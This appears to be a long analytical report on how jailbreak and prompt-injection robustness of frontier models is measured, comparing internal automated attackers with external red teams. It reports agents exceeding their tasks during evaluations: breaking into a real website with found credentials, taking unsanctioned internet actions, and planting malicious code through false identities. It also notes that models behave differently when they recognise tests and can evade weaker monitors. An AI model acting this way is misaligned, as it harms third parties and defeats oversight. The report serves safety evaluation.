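In their 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues saw some merit in training a model against attacks that keep improving. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, where this approach gave real robustness to the kinds of attack used in training, while training against a fixed set of attacks failed. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red applies this approach to language models, and Nasr is a co-author of the paper on it.

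Results since then are better but inconsistent. Wallace and colleagues found steady improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 when GPT-Red attacked each model adaptively. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security describes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, barely less than the 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0% was a clear improvement on the 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

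The two tests of GPT-5.6 used different attacks, so both results can be accurate. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which may explain the gap, though differences in scenarios or scoring could also account for some of it. A reader who had seen only OpenAI's series would have expected a larger gain on the other benchmark.

GPT-5.6's perfect score on the human-written attacks from the 2025 challenge doesn't prove the model is secure, because the test was static. OpenAI replayed attacks written before GPT-5.6 existed, and the people who wrote them might have found others that worked if they had been able to try again. Opus 5's figure has a different limit, as it allows only 15 attempts, compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

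### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of error: they flag harmless behavior as a successful attack, and they miss real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on the average measured rate as a formula:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

At very low rates, false alarms can outnumber real successes. The invented judge from the previous section, which wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, would give a rate of 0.5% for a system that no attack ever broke. That is ten times OpenAI's figure for direct injections. A measured rate of 0.05% is therefore possible only if false alarms are rarer than about one in 2,000. A simple program could plausibly achieve that, but a language model grading vague harms might not. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) reports 92% accuracy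 for the automated judge in its jailbreak test, which is about two wrong verdicts per run of 25 test cases. Such a judge can separate a weak model from a strong one, but it cannot distinguish an attack success rate of 0.05% from one of 0.5%.

For someone relying on a low rate, missed successes are the more dangerous error because they don't show up in the result. If a judge catches only half of the real successes, a true rate of 0.1% will be measured as 0.05%. The upper bound on the true rate after 3,000 apparent failures also doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

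Judge errors can even reverse a comparison, since a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against two systems half the time, and the judge grades about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes against one system and undercounts them against the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behavior, an error that was rare with other models.

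Testers can catch some of this by reading the results. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand after seeing one of their attackers score highly by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defence. In the competition, human judges settled appeals when the automatic scoring failed.

Sometimes the error is in the test requests rather than in how the judge scores the answers. One earlier study reported success rates above 80% for jailbreaks that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forbidden political help. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a model that answered them had often done nothing wrong.

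### From a small test to a large deployment

A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. Suppose each of many different queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 of these queries has a 90% chance of producing no dangerous answers, but 100,000 of them would almost certainly produce at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they occur. A pass or fail gives little information about a query that nearly always fails, so they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that this query produces the unwanted behavior. If the queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

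1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a deployment larger than the test will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They found that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. A test of 1,000 queries can then be used to estimate, for example, the highest probability among 100,000.

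Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, an error that gives a developer false confidence. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling full answers would have taken far more compute. A smaller experiment with sampled answers gave similar results.

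This forecast is better than assuming that a system with no failures in testing will have none in deployment, but it holds only if future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. A developer could learn from their method that one in a million ordinary attempts may succeed. The method would not have predicted the results of Nasr and colleagues, because their attackers changed the kind of query they sent.

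The model itself may also behave differently in deployment than in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the same attacks would have a lower success rate in testing than in deployment.

### What a developer can claim

A low rate is good evidence that a single attack from the tested source will probably fail against the tested version. In a like-for-like comparison, it can also show progress. If a new version cuts the rate per attempt from 0.5% to 0.05%, an attacker needs on average 2,000 attempts for each success instead of 200. This helps when repeated attempts are difficult, for example because the developer bans accounts that keep trying jailbreaks. It helps less against someone who can send hostile emails to a million inboxes at almost no cost. If an AI assistant reads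 the email in each inbox, a 0.05% rate means that about 500 assistants would follow the attacker's instructions.

A low attack success rate does not show that a skilled person with a week to work would fail, or that no reliable attack exists. It also doesn't cover classes of attack that nobody has tried. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, so the value of a clean result depends on how hard the testers tried. No success in 3,000 attempts is weak evidence if the developer replayed old emails, but much stronger if the attackers knew how the defence worked and could revise each email after seeing what the assistant did with the last one.

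## How do external red teams work, and where do they fall short?

To find out whether a skilled attacker with plenty of time could break its system, a developer can ask outside experts to try. Between May and August 2025, specialists from AISI, the UK government institute, attacked the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. The work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Most outside testers get less time and less access to the system.

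### Five kinds of outside tester

The terms vary from case to case, but the usual pattern is this:

| Tester | Access | Duration | Who sets the scope | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Pre-release versions, sometimes with safeguards off, and internal documents | From days to an ongoing partnership | The institute and the developer | Summaries in system cards, and the institute's own reports |
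| Contracted specialist | Pre-release versions, sometimes with filters off | Days or weeks | Mainly the developer | Usually a summary in the system card |
| Bug bounty participant | Usually the released product | As long as the programme runs | The developer | The rules, but rarely the attacks |
| Competition entrant | Models that the organisers connect to their platform | A fixed period | The organisers | Usually a paper with overall results |
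| Uninvited researcher | Whatever any customer gets, or a model's files if they are public | No limit, unless the company bans the account | The researcher | Whatever the researcher chooses |

Government institutes get the deepest access. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with companies under voluntary agreements. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped it find their weaknesses faster. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so AISI could attack the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked again after each round of repairs.

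Some of the weaknesses were in the product's settings, which let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. An attack suite aimed only at the model would have missed them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar partnership that gave both institutes access to the company's systems at several stages of development.

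Contracted specialists usually get a narrower task. SecureBio, a group that works on catastrophic biological risks, examined two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises SecureBio's findings in a few paragraphs. OpenAI also ran campaigns in which experts tried to get past the model's biological safeguards. The company supplied some of the forbidden requests and grading rubrics. Experts wrote other rubrics, but these followed OpenAI's classification of biological risks, so the company's view of what is dangerous shaped those rubrics too.

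The bug bounty for GPT-5.5 has an even more specific goal. Participants try to find a single jailbreak strategy that solves every one of a series of biological challenges. They are researchers whom OpenAI has invited or whose applications it has accepted. The bounty covers the model after release, so they attack the same safeguards that users face.

Competitions attract more people and can compare many models at once. AISI and Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran one on the security of AI agents. As in Nasr and colleagues' competition, the organisers chose the scenarios and the participants came up with the attacks.

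The findings of uninvited researchers are hard to compare with everyone else's. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI remarks that models look very easy to break on Twitter and sometimes very hard to break in company papers. Both impressions can be accurate, because a company may put most of its effort into blocking biological misuse and report on that in its system card, while someone online gets the same model to write something offensive within minutes.

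### Why testers count hours

AISI mainly measures a safeguard by the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. In most of its published comparisons, it counts a jailbreak as successful only if the model's answers are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A jailbreak that gets the model to comply but makes its answers much worse doesn't count.

The method has to be universal because, as Davies points out, a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. An attacker who got one forbidden answer by luck would still be stuck at the next question.

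One universal jailbreak is enough to prove a weakness, but a failed search shows only that one team with a certain kind of access found nothing in a certain number of hours. Suppose, as a crude model, that a team has the same chance of success in every hour, and that a search takes m hours on average. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then

e^(−T/m)

This probability is 5% when m is about T/3. A team that searches for 30 hours without success can rule out, with 95% confidence, only average search times below about 10 hours. This is the rule of three again, applied to hours instead of attempts. In real searches, the chance of success changes as people build on partial successes and run out of ideas, so the true uncertainty is larger.

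Davies himself calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team is working on better ones. Expert time doesn't include earlier work by other people. An expert can apply a public attack in minutes, though inventing it may have taken weeks. It also doesn't include work done by machines. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tool like that could reduce expert time even if the safeguards stayed just as strong.

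Expert time also doesn't measure how easy the attacker is to detect. Towards the end of the 2025 tests, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past OpenAI's full moderation system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI had switched off account bans for these tests, but an ordinary user who set off that many flags would probably have been banned before the attack was ready. Two systems that each take seven hours to break can therefore offer quite different protection if only one of them detects the attempt.

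### What AISI has measured

By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years and had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also shows that some of these jailbreaks had become much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one model's biological safeguards, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for a model released six months later. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

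The other comparisons show how uneven the progress has been:

| What AISI compared | Faster to break | Slower to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | 40 |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
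| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download. Its developer can't repair it after release, and users can remove safeguards such as monitoring.

The 40-fold difference is only a rough measure of the improvement, because it rests on two searches. Under the same crude model, if both systems had been equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 2% of the time. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average search times runs from about 1 to more than 1,000. AISI also chose these two models to illustrate a trend, and it doesn't name them. The better evidence of a real improvement is that breaking the second model required a new attack, whereas a known one was enough for the first.

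The two attacks were about equally effective once the experts had developed them. The first model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the second with 89%. These rates don't show whether a novice could have used the answers, but AISI expects a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the second one.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, even though one might expect them to be better at recognising what an attacker is trying to do. In the data from its competition with Gray Swan AI, a model's score on GPQA, a standard test of general capability, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it, because the attacker and the stronger model may be able to communicate in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand. AISI concludes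 that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

Newer results are also uneven. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published a comparison of four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Dollar costs are easier to compare than expert time when automated tools do part of the work. But withstanding the attacks again means only that the search for a jailbreak failed, so it doesn't contradict AISI's experience that a determined team eventually gets through.

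### GPT-5.5: six hours and an unverified repair

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "High", the second-highest level on its scale, and added safeguards for that level. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier identified conversations about cybersecurity, and a second, slower monitor blocked answers it classified as too dangerous. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and security professionals could apply for access with fewer restrictions.

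AISI separately tested the capabilities these safeguards have to contain by having GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

AISI's experts tested the safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over several turns. The result applies only to those requests, and the system card doesn't give their number. Even so, a single method that worked on all of them is clear evidence that the safeguards failed as a whole.

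OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards in response. AISI would normally have attacked the new configuration to see whether the updates worked, but the system card reports that a configuration issue in the version AISI received prevented it from verifying the final safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue in the deployed version, which would have been more serious because it would have affected the public. OpenAI's wording, which is closer to the source, refers to the version it provided to AISI.

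OpenAI had also commissioned external red-team campaigns against the final safeguards, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they produced. It doesn't say whether AISI's jailbreak was among the attacks it re-ran. Either way, re-running known jailbreaks is a regression test, which can't show how long an expert would need to find a new one. To learn that, AISI would have had to start a new search on a correctly configured copy.

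The six-hour figure is also imprecise. If searches like this one have a constant chance of success per hour, a single search of six hours is compatible with an average anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 200. The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six is almost no evidence of whether safeguards got better or worse, because the two searches concerned different kinds of misuse. The 2025 search concerned biological misuse, for which companies had built their strongest defences.

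### Where external tests fall short

External tests are often short, so testers have to choose what to leave out. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, during which it ran its biology evaluations and held open-ended conversations with the model. It found stronger guardrails than in OpenAI's previous leading model. But it did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could get past them, so it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could. Someone who knew only that SecureBio had tested the model before release could easily assume it had answered this question.

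A real attacker can keep going for months or wait for someone else to publish a useful technique. Longer red-team partnerships come closer to this. OpenAI concluded from its work with the two institutes that ongoing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before a release.

External red teams may also test a version that is never released. The snapshots SecureBio tested differed slightly from the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI released, and the group planned to repeat its evaluations on the final model. This problem is hard to avoid because developers keep changing a system until launch, partly in response to the tests. CAISI instead attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, after using early access to learn how it worked. The results applied to the real product, but users were already exposed to any vulnerabilities CAISI might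 find.

The access testers get can distort a result in either direction. With too little, they may measure the wrong thing. In one of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions about its abilities. CAISI avoided this in its cyber tests by switching to a version with reduced refusals whenever the launch version refused.

Testers with a lot of access may find weaknesses that a real attacker would struggle to reach. OpenAI points out that AISI had tools, information and protection from bans that no outsider would have, and that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder to find without them. Extensive access is therefore useful for finding weaknesses to fix, but less useful for estimating how soon a criminal would succeed. The weaknesses are still real, and secrecy about how a safeguard works gives little protection if the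 details leak.

Other researchers can rarely repeat an external test. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and its trends report doesn't identify the models behind the jailbreak times. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers as well as scientists. Developers also try to fix the weaknesses that a test finds, so even a second team with full instructions would be attacking a different system.

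Published figures for the same test can disagree. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while The Decoder, reporting AISI's findings, gives two of ten. AISI may have tested a later version or repeated the runs, but neither account explains the difference. With only ten attempts, chance alone could easily produce it.

Finally, the result depends on who is on the team. In July 2025, for example, CAISI's team found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team included experts in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and on further analysis they found that hijacking the agent could get them past those protections. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the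 computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

A team with only one of these skills might have reported two harmless bugs, or an agent that was vulnerable to hijacking but had other protections. Sinha and colleagues' comparison of the literature suggests that many teams have only one.

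Davies says his team at AISI has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. This makes the team a better test of new safeguards, but it also makes results from different years harder to compare. If experts need seven hours to break one model and seven hours to break its successor a year later, the successor may be considerably stronger, because the attackers have had another year of practice.

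### When a test reaches real systems

Outside testing also creates risks, because more people have models with safeguards removed and more organisations have to keep their test environments secure. In the summer of 2026, two of OpenAI's external testers had accidents while measuring how well models could hack.

The security firm Irregular built a hacking exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. The exercise's fictional target also happened to have the same name as a real domain. OpenAI reports that its model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials for the site.

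AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools because it wanted its simulated attacks to be realistic, and it had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs in late July went beyond their task and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

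AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. Its general security monitoring flagged the behavior on 28 July, about three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

These accidents also reduced outside testing. Irregular paused the evaluations involved, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs its tests. AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluation work about two months later, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026).

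## What happens when the same system is tested both ways?

Measuring how much the choice of tester matters would require an internal attack suite and an outside red team to attack the same version of a system, with the same goals, access and number of attempts, and one judge to score both. The available comparisons are much less controlled. The most useful ones come from OpenAI, which has published results from its own attackers and from outsiders for GPT-5.6 and a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The internal and external results often conflict, and differences in test conditions usually explain much of the disagreement.

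### Three searches for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 against cyber misuse with layers of safeguards like those of GPT-5.5, including a reasoning model used as a monitor. In Sol and Terra, additional classifiers track the model's internal activity as it generates an answer and can pause the answer partway through.

OpenAI worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company searched for these jailbreaks itself, as did four private red-teaming organisations and AISI.

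OpenAI's own automated search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single A100, a data-centre chip. OpenAI tested the jailbreaks it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and counted the tasks an attacker could complete with all the safeguards running. With the best jailbreak, an attacker could complete 10.0%. With blocking switched off, the same jailbreak allowed 83.0%, compared with 83.6% for the model without any jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore hardly impaired the model's abilities, and blocking kept the rate down to 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate for this attack fell to 0%.

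A jailbreak can score 10% on this test even if it gets past the safeguards at almost every tool call. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls, the jailbreak has a 99% chance of evading the safeguards at each call, and a single block ends the task. The chance of getting through the whole task is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A test that scored single answers would give the same jailbreak a success rate of 99%.

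The four private organisations got access on 3 June 2026 and tested for more than a month, using human experts and automated methods. They could read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt, which no customer can do. To count as universal, an attack first had to produce forbidden output on several test requests. OpenAI then assessed it on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything the organisations found before launch, but it doesn't report how many attacks there were or how serious.

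AISI could also see the monitor's reasoning, the classifier labels and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. It attacked in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

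### Why the GPT-5.6 results differ

All three searches found weaknesses. They differ mainly in what they show about the system after OpenAI repaired it. The drop from 10.0% to 0% concerns one known attack, so it is a regression test result. The statement that OpenAI mitigated all of the private organisations' findings also concerns known attacks, and does not show whether the same people could have found another one later. AISI searched again after repairs and succeeded each time.

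OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds. If there were three and AISI succeeded in all of them, the 95% lower bound on its chance of success in a similar round would be the cube root of 0.05, or about 37%. Five successes in five rounds would raise the bound to 55%. These bounds assume that the rounds were independent trials of equally strong systems. They were not, because OpenAI was making repairs between rounds. Still, AISI had also broken the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and of every earlier system whose safeguards it had tested, so another success was a reasonable forecast.

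Comparing AISI's hours with OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours does not establish that people are vastly more efficient than automated search. AISI's hours are the time it took to develop a working jailbreak, while the GPU hours are the total for a search that continued after its first success. The comparable figure would be the GPU hours used before the automated search found its first jailbreak, which OpenAI has not published.

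The strength of the jailbreaks is also hard to compare. OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for AISI's attacks with blocking switched on. AISI's attacks allowed long tasks to succeed, which makes them sound stronger than OpenAI's best attack, but that attack also allowed this in 10% of cases. OpenAI also didn't publish dates that would show whether its search and AISI's experts attacked the same version of the safeguards.

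Some of OpenAI's other internal tests had given mixed results for these safeguards. Sol scored 0.998 out of 1 on a set of synthetic cyber requests that tested whether the model itself answered safely. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity and 94.8% of high-risk biology activity. AISI's results would have been surprising given Sol's score alone, but the monitor's cyber result suggested that a patient attacker could find cases it missed. OpenAI also runs multi-turn jailbreak tests, in which automated attackers target the model without its full safeguards. When it published new results from these tests for GPT-5.6 in August, it called them "directional rather than definitive".

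### GPT-Red against human attackers

The most striking result in favour of an internal attacker concerns indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-Red that the model found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The defender was GPT-5.1, an older model without the later training against strong automated attackers. The scenarios came from OpenAI's internal rebuild of the 2025 competition.

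The comparison favored GPT-Red because it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them, and because OpenAI had trained it to attack the company's own models. The human attacks came from the competition's dataset. OpenAI removed the human-written text from each scenario and had its own attackers write a replacement.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without first trying it on the defender, and significantly better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from repeated trial and revision, which even an untrained attacker can use. The rest comes from GPT-Red's training, which made it more effective with the same number of queries and more inclined to use them.

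A smaller test makes the effect of training easier to see. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They had the same tools and could work on the scenarios in any order and apply lessons from one to the next. In three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

The 13% may also measure something different from the 84%. The announcement presents both figures as shares of scenarios, but the paper by Wallace and colleagues describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rates. If the human figure averages over individual attacks, it understates what the humans achieved as a group. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the humans beat the automated search because the organisers pooled their efforts. The pooled result matters more to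 a company whose product faces thousands of attackers, while what one person achieves is more relevant if the company is worried about a single attacker.

OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own replica of the competition, so small differences in the tools or scoring could also have affected the result. More importantly, both sides had to work on scenarios that the organisers had fixed in advance. Attackers do well under those conditions by searching a known space thoroughly, and they gain nothing by noticing that the space is incomplete. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, because humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. A person attacking a real email assistant might use a calendar invitation instead of an email, or combine two messages that are harmless on their own.

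### GPT-6 Astra: a higher refusal rate on a harder test

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber abilities, the highest level on the company's scale. Two days before releasing it in September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these figures come from a static test in which attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts, and they apply to the model without its production safeguards. The 95% confidence intervals run from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so chance can't explain the gap. On the corresponding test for high-risk biological requests, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol refused 5.8%, an even larger gap.

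But OpenAI had instructed the attackers to jailbreak past GPT models, which favours a new model. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. On a test built from attacks that beat the first model, the first scores 0% and the second scores about 90%. OpenAI's test is less extreme, since Sol refused more than half of the cyber prompts. OpenAI describes the low scores of earlier models as expected. The 91.5% is the more informative figure, because the attackers had not targeted Astra.

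To find out whether Astra had only learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker whose prompts it had not used for training. It published only a combined score of 91.5% for both halves. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 83% of the others, so its robustness extends to the unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that it had kept out of training and that could change their strategy during a conversation.

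### What other testers found in Astra

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks that could get past Astra and its safeguards together. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmarks, but a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. The company estimates that one part of this work used 200,000 GPU hours. That figure excludes the computing power the attackers used, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

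Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards. This time the developer found new jailbreaks, while the outside testers found none that met OpenAI's criteria. One likely reason is that OpenAI's red team could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, whereas the outside testers received feedback on what the safeguards had blocked and at which stage. The criteria may also have mattered. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid while preserving the model's ability to do the task, so an attack that produced forbidden but poor-quality answers would not have counted.

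OpenAI describes no jailbreak testing by AISI in the part of the card that covers these searches. AISI's most prominent result on Astra comes from a simulation that tested what the model would do on its own with the cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. That result is worrying, but it can't show how long an expert would need to get past the classifiers. AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network has the same limit, because the model again lacked its public guardrails, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

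According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing support the claim that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor. The evidence favours that claim. However, OpenAI also reported mitigating everything the four private organisations found in GPT-5.6, while AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks. Without a comparable AISI search, nobody can tell whether Astra would have resisted jailbreaks for longer. The improvement also may not have lasted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of those later models after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

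SecureBio, an outside group that had tested GPT-5.5, measured Astra's biology safeguards by sending both harmful and harmless requests to the protected system. OpenAI ran its own biology tests on the model alone.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe answers to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe answers to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| SecureBio: refusals of requests it thought the system should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
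| OpenAI: harmless requests that the model did not needlessly refuse | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests that the system allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Both testers found that Astra was safer than Sol and somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. However, SecureBio's refusal rates are much lower than OpenAI's rates of safe answers, even though SecureBio tested the system with its safeguards. The most plausible reason is that SecureBio counted refusals of requests it thought should be refused, while OpenAI measured whether answers complied with its own policy. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details could be safe by OpenAI's standard without counting as a refusal by SecureBio's. In its assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that answers to the requests Sol did not refuse varied substantially in risk, so the 17.1% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not a rate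 of dangerous answers.

### The same kind of attack, from two sources

Tests of prompt injection come closest to a direct comparison. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against both Sol and Astra, and Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 indirect injections selected from its own competitions in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reports the success rate per attempt, while Gray Swan estimates the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The formula for repeated independent attempts puts these figures on roughly the same scale.

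| Indirect injection test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-Red, calculated for 15 independent attempts | 44% | 3% |
| Gray Swan, estimated for 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The internal attacker looks more dangerous than the external one for Sol, but less dangerous for Astra. From Sol to Astra, the calculated rate for GPT-Red fell by a factor of about 14, while Gray Swan's rate fell by a factor of about 3. Both tests show progress, but OpenAI's figures alone would make the problem look much closer to being solved.

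A likely explanation is that OpenAI continued to train its models against GPT-Red's kind of attack, which gave Astra more training against the internal attacker than against the attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Gray Swan's scenarios also differed, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The conversion to 15 attempts is also crude, because it treats attempts as independent when GPT-Red revises its attacks. If weak scenarios are unevenly spread, the true figures would be lower. This would widen the gap for Astra, since 3% is already the highest rate that independent attempts could produce.

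Gray Swan's result makes Astra look less secure than the other result does, even though Gray Swan used a fixed collection of attacks and tested a version of Astra with safeguards. An attacker who could study Astra and revise each attempt might do better. OpenAI had already dropped its own fixed test of known injections against connectors when it released Astra, because recent models had saturated the test.

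A less exact comparison is possible for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on the benchmark that Schneier on Security describes, while every attack failed in the browser test. These results are compatible, because the browser result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. But the scenarios differ, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

### Separating the tester from the test

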